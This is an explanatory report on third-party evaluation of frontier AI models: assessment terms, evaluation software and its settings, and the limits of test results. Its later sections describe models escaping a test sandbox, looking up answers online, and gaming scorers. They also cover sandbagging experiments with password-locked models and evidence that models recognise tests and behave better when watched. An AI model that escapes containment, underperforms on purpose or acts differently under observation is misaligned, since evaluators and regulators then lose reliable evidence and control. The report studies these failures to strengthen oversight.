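# Third-party evaluation of frontier AI models as a governance tool, and how the evaluations themselves can be verified

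## What a third-party AI evaluation is

A third-party AI evaluation is a test of an AI model by an organisation that neither built the model nor buys it. The evaluator gives the model tasks or tries to break its safeguards, then scores the results and reports them to the developer, a government or the public. Most of this work concerns severe harm. It tests, for example, whether a model could help someone break into computer systems or make a biological weapon, and whether the measures meant to prevent that would work.

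Developers run such tests themselves. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons for bringing in outsiders as well. The people who build a system do not foresee all of its risks, and a company in a hurry to release has a commercial interest in deciding that the system is safe enough. Customers, insurers and governments cannot easily check that decision, because much of the evidence is confidential, some of it for good reason. An outsider with access to the evidence can examine it for them.

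### Frontier models and the two kinds of test

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Brundage and colleagues count a model as frontier if its performance on a broad set of general benchmarks is no more than a year behind the best. A model can therefore leave the frontier without changing, because other models have overtaken it. They define the class by capability rather than by the computing power used in training, because capability bears more directly on risk. However, evaluators cannot always measure capability before choosing which models to test. The British government's AI Security Institute explains in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that it used training compute as a rough predictor of capability, and that this could miss some risky systems.

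A capability evaluation measures what a model can do. One common task is the "capture the flag" exercise, borrowed from hacking competitions. The evaluator hides a "flag", usually a short string of text, on a computer so that an intruder can reach it only by exploiting a weakness. The model gets tools for running commands and has to find the flag. A program then checks the model's answer, so no human needs to judge the attempt.

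A safety evaluation measures how a model tends to behave, or how well its safeguards hold. A tester might ask for help with a particular crime, then reword the request, split it into innocent-looking parts or invent a cover story, and record whether the model complies. Other safety evaluations measure tendencies that appear when no one is trying to bypass the safeguards. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, Anthropic looked for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and self-preservation, among other things. It found some sycophancy in every model it tested except OpenAI's o3, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*.

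Good safeguards can hide a model's capabilities. A model that refuses to hack will fail a capture-the-flag hacking test, however skilled it is. Evaluators therefore use elicitation, which means drawing out the best performance a model is capable of. The AI Security Institute's elicitation methods include breaking a model's safeguards.

Some tests need people. In what the institute calls expert red teaming, specialists probe a model in open-ended ways. In an uplift study, researchers compare how well people do a task with the model's help and with existing tools such as internet search. The institute estimated that its quick automated tests took a few days and its fullest assessments several weeks, which is a problem when a release date is near. It planned to run the quick tests first and the slower ones only if the results were surprising or worrying.

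### From a test to a certificate

People often call all of this work "auditing", but product-safety specialists use several terms for it, with different meanings. The standard definitions are in *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary from ISO and IEC, the two international bodies that write most technical standards. To see how the terms differ, suppose a rule lets a developer release a model only if the model solves at most 20% of a named set of cyber tasks. The set holds 100 capture-the-flag exercises, and the developer reports that its new model solved 14.

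Evaluation means running the tasks. Someone gives the model the 100 exercises and counts the flags. ISO/IEC call this testing, which they define as determining a characteristic of a thing by a set procedure. The resulting number alone is not enough to decide whether to release the model.

A verifier looks for objective evidence that a developer's claim is true. If the developer says its model solved 14 exercises, the verifier might read the logs or run the exercises again. ISO/IEC uses "verification" for claims about things that have already happened. It uses "validation" for claims about a future use, where it means confirming only that the claim is plausible. A verifier could therefore confirm that the model solved 14 exercises, but not a promise that it will never help a criminal.

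An audit is broader than an evaluation. The auditor gathers several kinds of evidence, including test results, on how far the developer meets requirements fixed in advance. For example, the auditor may check whether the company tested every version it released, and whether anyone approved the release before the scores came in. Brundage and colleagues want audits of frontier developers to combine evaluation with verification, based on deep access to non-public information. They argue that model tests are not enough because risk also comes from a company's security, its decision-making and the models it uses only internally.

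Certification is a third party's formal statement that the model meets the rule. If the developer issues the same statement about its own model, it is called a declaration. An accreditation body examines the evaluator or certifier, not the model, and attests that the organisation is competent, impartial and consistent in its work.

So far, outsiders have mostly supplied evaluation and verification. In a piece written before February 2025, the AI Security Institute considered the science "too nascent" for an independent test to certify that a model is safe. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has declined to call its early work on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude an "audit". *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes that work as informal pilots under a non-disclosure agreement. METR had no right to tell outsiders what it found, and it lacked the access a proper evaluation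 would need.

A later case comes closer to verification. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) assesses the company's own account of the risk from AI that speeds up AI research. METR saw a private version of the report and other non-public data. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. The review gives a reasoned opinion on the company's claim rather than certifying it.

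### First, second and third parties

ISO/IEC define three parties by their relation to the thing being tested. The first party provides it. The second party has a "user interest" in it, as a buyer does. The third party is independent of the provider and has no user interest. The distinction matters because only a third party can certify or accredit. Standards Portal's *Conformity assessment approaches* lists both roles as "N/A" for suppliers and buyers.

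A security firm that a developer pays to run the 100 exercises could be a first or third party. ISO/IEC warn against inferring these labels from a contract, so the answer depends on who controls the work, not who pays for it. An outside body that acts on the provider's behalf and under its control performs a first-party activity. ISO/IEC's example is a consultant who carries out a company's internal audit. If the firm runs the developer's tasks with the developer's settings and hands over the scores for the developer to use as it likes, it is a first-party tester. If it chooses its own methods and may publish whatever it finds, it has a fair claim to be a third party, though the fee may still bias it.

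The industry uses "third-party" more loosely. In *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an association of developers, applies the term to outside assessors who confirm the developer's work, test the model by different methods, or supplement the developer's staff when it lacks people or expertise. Under ISO/IEC's definition, the supplementary work will often be first-party, since the outsiders are in effect working as the developer's staff.

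Control also comes in degrees. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR controlled its conclusions, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information, including evidence for those conclusions. METR could disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on the redacted information.

Accenture, the consulting company, is harder to classify. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) presents it as an independent evaluator, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. But in December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture and Claude training for about 30,000 Accenture staff. A firm that builds part of its business on a product has an interest in it as a user, which suggests that Accenture is a second party.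 It may even be a first party, because ISO/IEC put a product's promoters in that category.

A government institute that tests models under a voluntary agreement is hard to classify. The AI Security Institute describes itself as a third-party evaluator, but ISO/IEC list regulators among their examples of second parties, because a regulator that enforces consumer-protection law represents the users. *Conformity Assessment Basics*, from the US standards agency NIST, lists government separately from the first, second and third parties, with a unique role where regulatory requirements are concerned. Neither description fits the institute well, because it enforces nothing under a voluntary agreement. "Third party" seems the right term as long as the institute has no power over the release and is not testing for a government department that wants to buy the model.

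A third-party evaluator is not necessarily impartial. ISO/IEC use a separate term, impartiality, for freedom from bias and conflicts of interest. OpenAI and Anthropic might each count as a third party to the other under ISO/IEC's definition, because neither controls the other. But they are direct competitors, so their impartiality would be in doubt.

### Who does the work

The field is small. In August 2025 the Frontier Model Forum wrote that few organisations could carry out rigorous and secure assessments, and that they had no technical standards to follow. METR, one of the best known, studies how far models can act on their own and whether they speed up AI research. In August 2026 it reported that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend. SecureBio specialises in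 biological risks. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, builds tools for examining how AI systems behave.

Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test models before release. The UK institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, covers misuse in chemistry, biology and hacking, as well as autonomous behaviour, effects on society and the strength of safeguards. Brundage and colleagues credit the two bodies with finding safety problems that developers then addressed before release.

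Other organisations work on how testing and auditing should be done. AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, is a think tank that wants every frontier developer to undergo effective outside audits. Brundage, a co-founder, writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that it will work on standards, tools and policy, and does not aim to be the auditor itself, apart from some pilot projects. AVERI is a founding member of the AI Evaluator Forum, which has published a first standard for evaluations, AEF-1. Some of AVERI's staff helped to write the standard, and Brundage calls it an early "bronze standard".

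### From pilots to pledges

Outside testing of frontier models began as an informal, voluntary arrangement between companies and researchers. In 2023 the main tester was the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose evaluation team later became METR. Anthropic's *Red teaming and model evaluations* mentions its work on the company's systems. In July of that year several developers made voluntary commitments at the White House that included red teaming, and from November the British government built up an institute that later tested models before release by agreement with the companies. The European Union's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI went further. According to Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), signatories must have independent outside evaluators assess their models for the gravest risks, except when a model is already proven comparably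 safe or a reasonable search finds no evaluator. Even so, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) described safety testing in July 2026 as dependent on the companies' voluntary cooperation. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of outside evaluators working inside the company, in an essay that Gyges (2026) quotes and disputes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*. Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI that day, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. On 29 September executives of six companies, including Google, Meta and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it provides for an independent external auditor or evaluator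 to assess whether a company's internal controls work, but creates no new regulatory requirements.

### The example rule

Pledges and laws of this kind need something definite to test, such as the invented rule that a model may be released only if it solves at most 20% of a named set of cyber tasks. Developers want high scores on most AI benchmarks, but under this rule they want a low one, so a weak test or a half-hearted attempt works in their favour. An official who is told that a model solved 14 out of 100 tasks has at least five questions to ask.

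1. Was the test good? The Frontier Model Forum itself suggests checking whether capture-the-flag exercises measure real offensive ability or only puzzle-solving. A model could fail most of the 100 and still be able to break into a company's network.
2. Was it run properly? With better tools or more attempts, the same model might have captured 25 flags, and the rule would then forbid its release.
3. On which model? The developer may have gone on training after the test, or the evaluator may have worked with a version that refused many of the tasks.
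4. By whom? The score could come from the developer's own staff, from a contractor under its control or from an evaluator free to publish a bad result.
5. Who says so? The official may have the evaluator's full report, or only a sentence about it in the developer's launch announcement. And if the evaluator vouches for the score, someone still has to vouch for the evaluator.

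## What evaluation software does and which choices change the score

Evaluation software gives a model its tasks, carries out the model's actions, scores the results and keeps a record. A short script would be enough for exam questions, but hacking exercises need more because the model acts over many turns and its commands must run where they can do no harm. The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect*, an open-source framework developed with Meridian Labs, handles both kinds of test.

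### One exercise, step by step

To run the 100 capture-the-flag exercises from the example rule in Inspect, an evaluator needs a task definition made up of a dataset, a solver and a scorer. For each exercise, the dataset holds the instructions, the correct flag and any files needed on the computer the model will explore.

The model usually stays on the servers of its developer or a cloud company. Inspect exchanges text with it through an API, the interface that lets one program use another. Inspect can connect to more than 20 providers, or run a downloaded model on the evaluator's own machines. The evaluator names the model in a single setting, so it is easy to give several models the same exercises.

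The solver lets the model act. A language model only produces text, so Inspect's standard agent, a kind of program many evaluators call a scaffold, works in a loop. It sends the model the instructions and a list of tools, such as a command line. The model replies with a command, Inspect runs it and returns the output, and the model responds with its next step. The loop ends when the model submits the right flag, uses up its submissions or hits a limit. One of the institute's examples allows three submissions and 30 messages.

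The commands run in a sandbox, an isolated environment with its own files and programs. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Sandboxing*, each exercise gets its own sandbox, and the configuration that Inspect generates cuts off network access. But if an evaluator writes a custom configuration, for instance to add a second computer for the model to attack, it replaces the generated one. Docker, the standard sandbox software, then allows internet access unless the evaluator turns it off. Inspect's web search tool works outside the sandbox, whichever configuration is used.

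Poor isolation can cause damage outside the test and make scores unreliable. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* mentions reports that OpenAI models escaped their testing environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In late 2025 CAISI searched its old logs for cheating on Cybench, a public set of 40 capture-the-flag exercises. It found four cases, three by GPT-5 and one by o3, in which a model had solved an exercise by looking up a flag or a walkthrough online. Cutting off the internet would not have fully solved the problem, because agents also found a flag accidentally left in a configuration file.

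The scorer runs last. For a capture-the-flag exercise, it only checks whether the submitted answer contains the correct flag. For free-text answers, evaluators often use a language model as the grader. Inspect's standard grader uses the model under test to grade its own answers unless the evaluator specifies another model.

### The run record

Inspect writes a log for each task it runs. The UK AI Security Institute's *Log Files* lists the log's contents, including the model, the solver and its settings, the number of tokens (word fragments) the model read and wrote, and whether the run finished. For every exercise, the log holds the input, the model's output, the correct answer and the score. An official told that a model scored 14 out of 100 could use the log to see whether all 100 exercises ran, whether the model refused some, and how it captured the 14 flags.

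By default, Inspect's log includes the raw exchange with the model's provider only for the first few calls and for errors. If an evaluator corrects a score with Inspect's editing function, the log keeps the old score, the editor's name and the reason. But the log is an ordinary file that someone could alter by other means, so a regulator who does not trust the evaluator would need signed records.

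### Settings that move a score

Two honest evaluators can run the same 100 exercises on the same model and get different results. These settings matter most:

- The prompt tells the model what to do and how to present its answer. A model can solve a problem and still fail because it answered in the wrong form.
- The tools determine what the model can do without building its own equipment. A professional hacker has specialised software, and a model with only a bare command line has to manage without it.
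- The reasoning budget sets how much the model may think before it answers. More thinking usually raises the score and always costs more.
- The number of attempts decides how often the model may fail before the exercise counts as a failure.
- A time limit, or a limit on messages, tokens or money, stops the model in the middle of its work. A model that would have found the flag an hour later gets no credit.
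- A refusal gets the same score as a failure, unless the evaluator looks for refusals and deals with them separately.
- The grader model makes no difference to a flag, but it can decide whether a free-text answer passes.

The prompt alone can change a model's score. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports results for GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on three sets of high-school competition mathematics. The model's scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt recommended by its developer, Z.ai. That prompt only asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. A difference of that size could decide whether a model complies with a rule that sets a fixed limit.

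CAISI also warns that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of software repair, tend to be lower than other evaluators'. It attributes this to differences in the prompt, the scaffold and the token budget. Its token budget for that test was half its budget for capture-the-flag exercises. For its capability tests, CAISI used versions of the leading American models with some safeguards switched off. The public versions, which have those safeguards on, might score lower.

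The choice of tasks can also change how models rank. On CTF-Archive Diamond, a set of difficult capture-the-flag challenges, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 70.5% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview 65.6%. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known weaknesses in Chrome's code engine into working attacks, Mythos Preview led 57.2% to 40.7%. Either could reasonably be the "named set of cyber tasks" in the rule, and the choice between them would change which model scores higher.

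### How many attempts?

The example rule does not mention attempts, and without that number its 20% limit has no definite meaning. Take a model that has a 15% chance of capturing the flag on each attempt, at exercises of equal difficulty, and suppose that the attempts are independent. With one attempt at each exercise it will solve about 15 of the 100 and pass. The chance that it fails five times in a row is 0.85^5, or about 0.444. The chance that it succeeds at least once in five attempts is therefore

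1 − 0.85^5 = 0.556, or 55.6%.

The same model now solves about 56 exercises and fails by a wide margin. It would fail even with two attempts per exercise, because its chance of solving each one at least once would be 1 − 0.85^2, or 27.8%.

The rule must also define how to combine the attempts. If an exercise counts as solved when any of the five attempts succeeds, the expected score is 55.6%. If the evaluator averages all attempts, the expected score stays at 15%. If at least three of the five must succeed, it drops to 2.7%. For a rule about hacking, "any of the five" seems the right choice, because an attacker who can keep trying needs to succeed only once. Someone deciding whether to rely on a model for routine work would care more about the average.

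Real exercises vary in difficulty, which affects how much extra attempts raise the score. If the model always solves the same 15 of 100 exercises and never the other 85, it scores 15% with either one attempt or five. If it has a 30% chance of solving each exercise in half of the set and no chance on the rest, it averages 15% with one attempt and 41.6% with five. A regulator therefore cannot work out the five-attempt score from the one-attempt score, so the evaluator has to run the attempts.

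The kind of attempt also matters. Inspect's "attempts" setting lets the model submit another answer after a wrong one in the same session, so it keeps everything it has learned so far. Inspect's term for separate runs of the same exercise is "epochs". A rule requiring "five attempts" could mean either.

### What a regulator could standardise

A regulator could fix the task format, the settings, the quality checks and the contents of the run record. Voluntary guidance for evaluators already contains much of the material. *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard*, by Black, Arbeid and colleagues, sets out what a new test needs before the UK institute will add it to its collection of tests for autonomous abilities. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include Britain, the United States and the European Union, completed a guide for third-party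 evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in July 2026. The guide builds on NIST AI 800-2, a draft that NIST put out for comment in January 2026 through *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

AI 800-2 covers both language models and agents. It divides its advice into choosing a goal and a benchmark, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results. The network takes three principles of test design from it: results should be comparable, the test should resemble real use as far as practical, and costs should stay under control. The network's own guide leaves agent tests out of scope, although it notes that much of its advice applies to them, so it only partly covers hacking exercises like those in the example rule. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the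 network's next guidance will give particular attention to agents. In November NIST's centre, now renamed CAISSI, published a further draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), with comments due by 22 February.

The task format is the easiest part to standardise. Black and colleagues require every test to use Inspect, follow a common template and be scored automatically. They recommend pass or fail as the main score. If a model does the grading, they want it only to compare an answer with a known correct one, because models that assign marks have known problems with accuracy and bias. With a common format, a regulator could ask another evaluator to rerun a developer's test.

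Settings are harder to standardize, because the best settings for one model may be poor for another. The network wants evaluators to score all models in the same way, but lets them adapt the prompt when the aim is to find out what a model can do. A regulator could set minimum conditions instead of exact settings. A more usable version of the example rule might count a flag if the model captures it in any of five separate runs, and require that each run has a command line, at least a million tokens and no active safeguards. The evaluator could then improve the prompt and tools, but could not help the model pass the test by giving it too few resources to capture the flag.

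Tuning the prompt on the same exercises that produce the final score gives a misleading result. The network calls this one of the most common and serious mistakes in elicitation. It suggests setting aside two to five exercises for a first look, using 70–80% for tuning and keeping 20–30% for the final score. With 100 exercises, only 20 to 30 would count towards the 20% limit and the statistical error would be larger, so a regulator who wants 100 exercises in the final score needs a bigger set.

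Quality checks matter more under the example rule than in an ordinary benchmark, because a broken exercise helps the developer. If a bug made 31 of the 100 exercises unsolvable, 14 captured flags would be 14% of the full set but just over 20% of the exercises that worked. Black and colleagues ask for a log showing that a person or a frontier model has completed at least one exercise, preferably one in each category. They also want the test's author to run it on a frontier model and read the logs for tool failures and other faults. Requiring one completed exercise is a low bar, since it is little evidence that the other 99 work. A regulator could ask for a known solution to each. For tests with a grader model, the network recommends comparing the grader's verdicts with human ones on a representative sample.

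The network wants evaluators to keep the full logs of each run, including the grader's, along with the model version, the provider, the exact version of the test code and all relevant settings. It also wants each log labelled as debugging, tuning or the final test. A developer who wants a low score could run the test ten times and report only the lowest result, and a regulator would need the complete set of labelled logs to find the other nine runs.

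Fixed settings have limits. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), NIST published a draft framework in August 2026 that helps organisations build their own evaluations instead of relying on "one-size-fits-all tests". Fixed settings also become outdated. Black and colleagues want a new test to stay difficult for the next 12 to 24 months, and a legal rule could easily remain in force longer. It would make sense for the law to require a current protocol and leave the details to a body that can update them.

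### Other tools

Moonshot, from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, does roughly the same job as Inspect, and the network's guide recommends either. Inspect Scout analyses the transcripts a test produces. Dioptra, which NIST released in 2024, measures how much certain attacks degrade an AI system's performance.

ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian research institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI released COMPL-AI in 2024. It translates the broad duties in the EU's AI Act into measurable technical requirements and links them to existing benchmarks. This gives lawyers and engineers a common list to work from. But the translation is the researchers' own reading of the Act, and a good score does not prove that a company has met its legal duties.

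### The case for shared tools, and the costs

If every evaluator uses the same open software, their results are easier to compare and outsiders can look for mistakes in the code. It also saves new evaluators work, since Inspect comes with more than 200 ready-made tests. The main drawbacks are that test items can leak, developers can train models to do well on the tests, and a bug in the software can affect every evaluator's results.

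Test items leak when they, or their solutions, get into a model's training data. The model may then remember an answer instead of working it out. Black and colleagues require authors to include a "canary string", a unique code that helps detect whether the test files are in a training set. The string cannot prevent a leak, and it will not detect a copy of the test items that someone has posted without it.

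Evaluators can keep tasks secret to stop them leaking into training data. A voluntary NIST testing programme launched in July 2026 gives models "blind" data that they should not have seen in training. Defense One (2026) reports that the programme starts with image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety. CAISI has a private software test, PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another language. GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% on the public SWE-Bench Verified but only 41.7% on PortBench, while GPT-5.5 scored 81.0% and 78.0%. Leakage may explain part of GLM-5.2's drop, but the two tests measure different skills, and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 also fell, from 87.1% to 60.7%.

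Under the example rule, leaked exercises can hurt an honest developer, because a model that has memorised the flags will score too high. The developer therefore has a reason to keep the exercises out of its training data. A dishonest developer could use them to train its model to fail or refuse those exercises while leaving its other hacking skills intact. Even without such training, a model that recognises a well-known test may behave differently. Keeping the exercises secret makes both problems less likely, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the exercises are any good.

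The UK institute makes Inspect public but keeps the tests it accepts under Black and colleagues' standard in a private collection, which seems a sensible compromise. According to the UK AI Security Institute, the Canadian AI Safety Institute similarly wants evaluators to be as open as possible about their aims and methods, but to withhold sensitive material such as datasets on cyberattacks or biological weapons. Under a rule governing model release, a second evaluator could inspect the private tests on the regulator's behalf.

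Evaluators who share code also share its bugs. CVE-Bench tests whether a model can exploit known software vulnerabilities. When CAISI examined its own version, it found that several models had received credit for producing the required effect on the target computer without using the intended vulnerability. Anyone who ran the same tasks with the same scorer would have made the same mistake, and their matching results would have looked like confirmation. Because the benchmark was public, its developers could learn of the loopholes and fix them for everyone.

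The UK AI Security Institute's release notes for Inspect list fixes for a bug that dropped some sandbox events from the record and another that misread certain edits to scores. Neither bug shows that a published result was wrong, but both affected the records that a regulator would rely on. A rule should therefore name the software version as well as the test, and require a rerun if a later fix could change the result. Having a second evaluator repeat the test with independently written software would also help when a score is close to the limit.

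## What a test result can and cannot show

Suppose the software worked, the run record is complete and the model really did capture 14 of the 100 flags. Under the example rule, the developer may now release it. But the rule is there to keep a dangerous hacking tool away from criminals, and a low score serves that purpose only if five premises hold:

1. The tasks represent the danger.
2. The evaluator's elicitation was strong.
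3. The model did not hold back.
4. The chance error is small.
5. The model and its use after release match what the evaluator tested.

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) drew up a similar list of assumptions for AI evaluations in general and concluded that many had no good justification yet. They want regulators to make developers state each assumption and defend it before outside experts. If a developer cannot, they argue, nobody should infer anything from the result beyond the specific tests.

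### Tasks that stand in for the danger

Evaluators cannot let a model attack a real hospital, so they use stand-in tasks, such as capture-the-flag hacking exercises. A low score is reassuring only if a model that fails the stand-in would also fail at the real task, which may not be true. For example, a criminal can get into a company's network by tricking an employee into handing over a password, and a model that writes persuasive messages could help with that even if it could not solve any of the exercises.

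Evaluators can reply that they work with people who know how attackers operate, so they cover the routes that matter. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this could work for misuse, because the evaluators only have to find the routes that human attackers would find. Finding those routes is harder if the attacker is a well-funded government. Barnett and Thiergart see no comparable answer for a model acting on its own, which might take a route that no human has thought of.

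Tasks closer to real attacks are expensive. EquiStamp, a company that evaluates models, was asked for a harder version of a popular cyber benchmark, in which models must exploit serious unpublished flaws. Its chief executive told Axios that doing this responsibly would mean buying such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments. At one flaw per exercise, 100 exercises would cost $5–10 million.

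### Why a failure proves less than a success

One success is enough to show that a model can capture a flag, provided it did not look up the answer. If it fails, it may lack the skill, or the test settings may have held it back. To prove that it lacks the skill, an evaluator would have to rule out every prompt, tool and agent program that anyone might try. How much a failure shows therefore depends on how thoroughly the evaluator tried to get the model to succeed. An official who receives the score without an account of that effort cannot tell whether the model was incapable or badly tested.

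A bad result also needs careful reading when a test measures a model's tendencies rather than its capabilities. Many reports of models lying or blackmailing people come from staged experiments with conflicting instructions or threats of shutdown, and CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* warns that they are easy to misread. The UK AI Security Institute has complained that many tests for scheming rest on anecdotes and lack hypotheses, according to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*. Misbehaviour in a staged scenario shows that it is possible, but gives little idea of how often it would happen in ordinary use.

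However hard the evaluator tries, someone may find a better way to draw out the model's abilities the week after release. For misuse, this problem can be handled fairly well, because the evaluator only needs to get more out of the model than attackers will. Barnett and Thiergart suggest giving evaluators advantages that the public lacks, such as a version without safety training and the ability to fine-tune it (train it further on chosen examples). If an evaluator with those advantages cannot get the model to score above 20%, a criminal with ordinary access probably cannot either. This approach does not work for open-weight models, which anyone can fine-tune. It also does not work for a model acting on its own, because the evaluator then has to get close to the model's true limit, and Barnett and Thiergart do not know how anyone could show that an evaluator had done so.

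Evaluators may have less time and access than they need. Some told Axios in July 2026 that they had days instead of weeks to test a model before its release. They often share one connection to the model with other testers, and its usage caps rule out large tests.

### Models that hold back

A model may also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *When can we trust model evaluations?* lists "no evaluation gaming" as the key assumption of any test that simply runs a model on a set of tasks. Sandbagging can occur without a scheming model, because a developer could deliberately train a model to do it or cause it by accident through a shallow attempt to remove a dangerous skill.

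*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) tested whether evaluators could detect sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. A red team prepared five models, two of which, both built on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, underperformed on at least one test unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were honest, but the red team could give them distracting quirks, such as using too many double negatives. A blue team, which did not know which models were which, had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. It classified one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagger and accusing all three honest models of sandbagging. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly.

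Training the sandbagging models on a single correct answer to a question from the test restored their full performance. It was less useful for detecting sandbagging, because it sometimes raised the honest models' scores too. That hardly matters for the example rule, since the regulator wants to know the model's full ability, whatever was hiding it. But training on other tasks did not help, and Taylor and colleagues caution that their password-locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that sandbags in pursuit of its own goals. Their tests also had clear correct answers, so training may work less well on open-ended tasks.

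Another way to detect deliberate underperformance comes from psychologists who examine people suspected of faking memory loss. On a multiple-choice test, someone who does not know the answers will do about as well as a guesser. Someone who does much worse must know the right answers in order to avoid them. In *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026), small language models told to underperform favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answers, so they did not score much worse than a guesser. The method would not work for capture-the-flag exercises, because a guesser already scores about zero.

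### Whether models recognise a test

To hold back only in tests, a model has to recognise them. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well models can do this. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models which were which. Each model answered up to five questions per transcript, chosen to bring out its best performance. The researchers calculated the AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1.

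The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 highest. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older ones. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 benchmark by Needham and others, in which nine frontier models scored at most 0.83 overall but up to 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work. The two sets of transcripts differ, so comparing the scores does not show a reliable trend.

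These numbers measure what a model can recognise when asked. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper bound on what it would notice unprompted, which assumes that the model answers honestly. Nobody has tested that assumption. Li and colleagues also took their examples of real use from public collections, which may not resemble a developer's own traffic.

Anthropic's audits look for signs that awareness of being tested influences a model's choices. An investigator uses tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge then scores each transcript. For Claude Mythos 5.2, 43% of the transcripts showed test awareness connected to a concrete choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These figures appear in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), which objects that Anthropic gives little or no indication of how much the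 awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

### Whether awareness changes the result

The evidence is mixed. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes a joint project with OpenAI in which OpenAI's o3 behaved better when its reasoning treated the situation as a test. Apollo edited the reasoning that o3 wrote out before acting. Removing thoughts about being in a test raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such thoughts lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%.

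peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added one line to a task designed to tempt models into cheating. The line stated that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring "agent behaviour". Claude Fable 5.2 then cheated in 7% of runs instead of 34%, while Fable 5.1 only went from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

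OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the opposite direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* compared safety tests with similar situations in real use, where an agent meets a warning or a restriction in the middle of a long task. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for made a large one, and true and false descriptions moved the results in opposite directions. This fits peralice's result, since the added line stated the test's purpose as well as its existence.

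A model may also answer differently depending on who seems to be testing it. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko describes an experiment in which researchers at Transluce kept the tasks the same and changed who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but models gave more cautious answers to people who seemed to work at AI companies. Older models sometimes mentioned the user's identity in their reasoning. Newer ones do not, so an evaluator who reads the reasoning will not see why the answers changed.

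Apollo concludes from evidence of this kind that tests based only on behaviour are becoming less informative. If a model can recognise a test and behaves better when it does, good behaviour no longer distinguishes a safe model from one that is safe only under observation. Reading the model's reasoning does not solve the problem. In Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, unspoken awareness of being tested appeared at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for stated awareness. Apollo therefore wants evaluators to assume that awareness is always present and materially affects the result, and to have access to the model's internal activity. Deeper access would help Apollo's own work, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the Mythos figures are Anthropic's. In *Apollo Update May 2026*, Apollo made evaluations its second priority, behind research into how scheming arises, partly because tests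 of today's models cannot show what the next generation will do.

The assumption is a sensible precaution, but Hsu and Arnesen's results mean that an evaluator cannot know in advance which way the error goes. Most of these experiments also concern how models behave, whereas the example rule depends on hacking skill, and there is less evidence that released models hide skills unprompted. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* points out that much of what researchers know about sandbagging comes from models' written reasoning, which developers may stop keeping readable.

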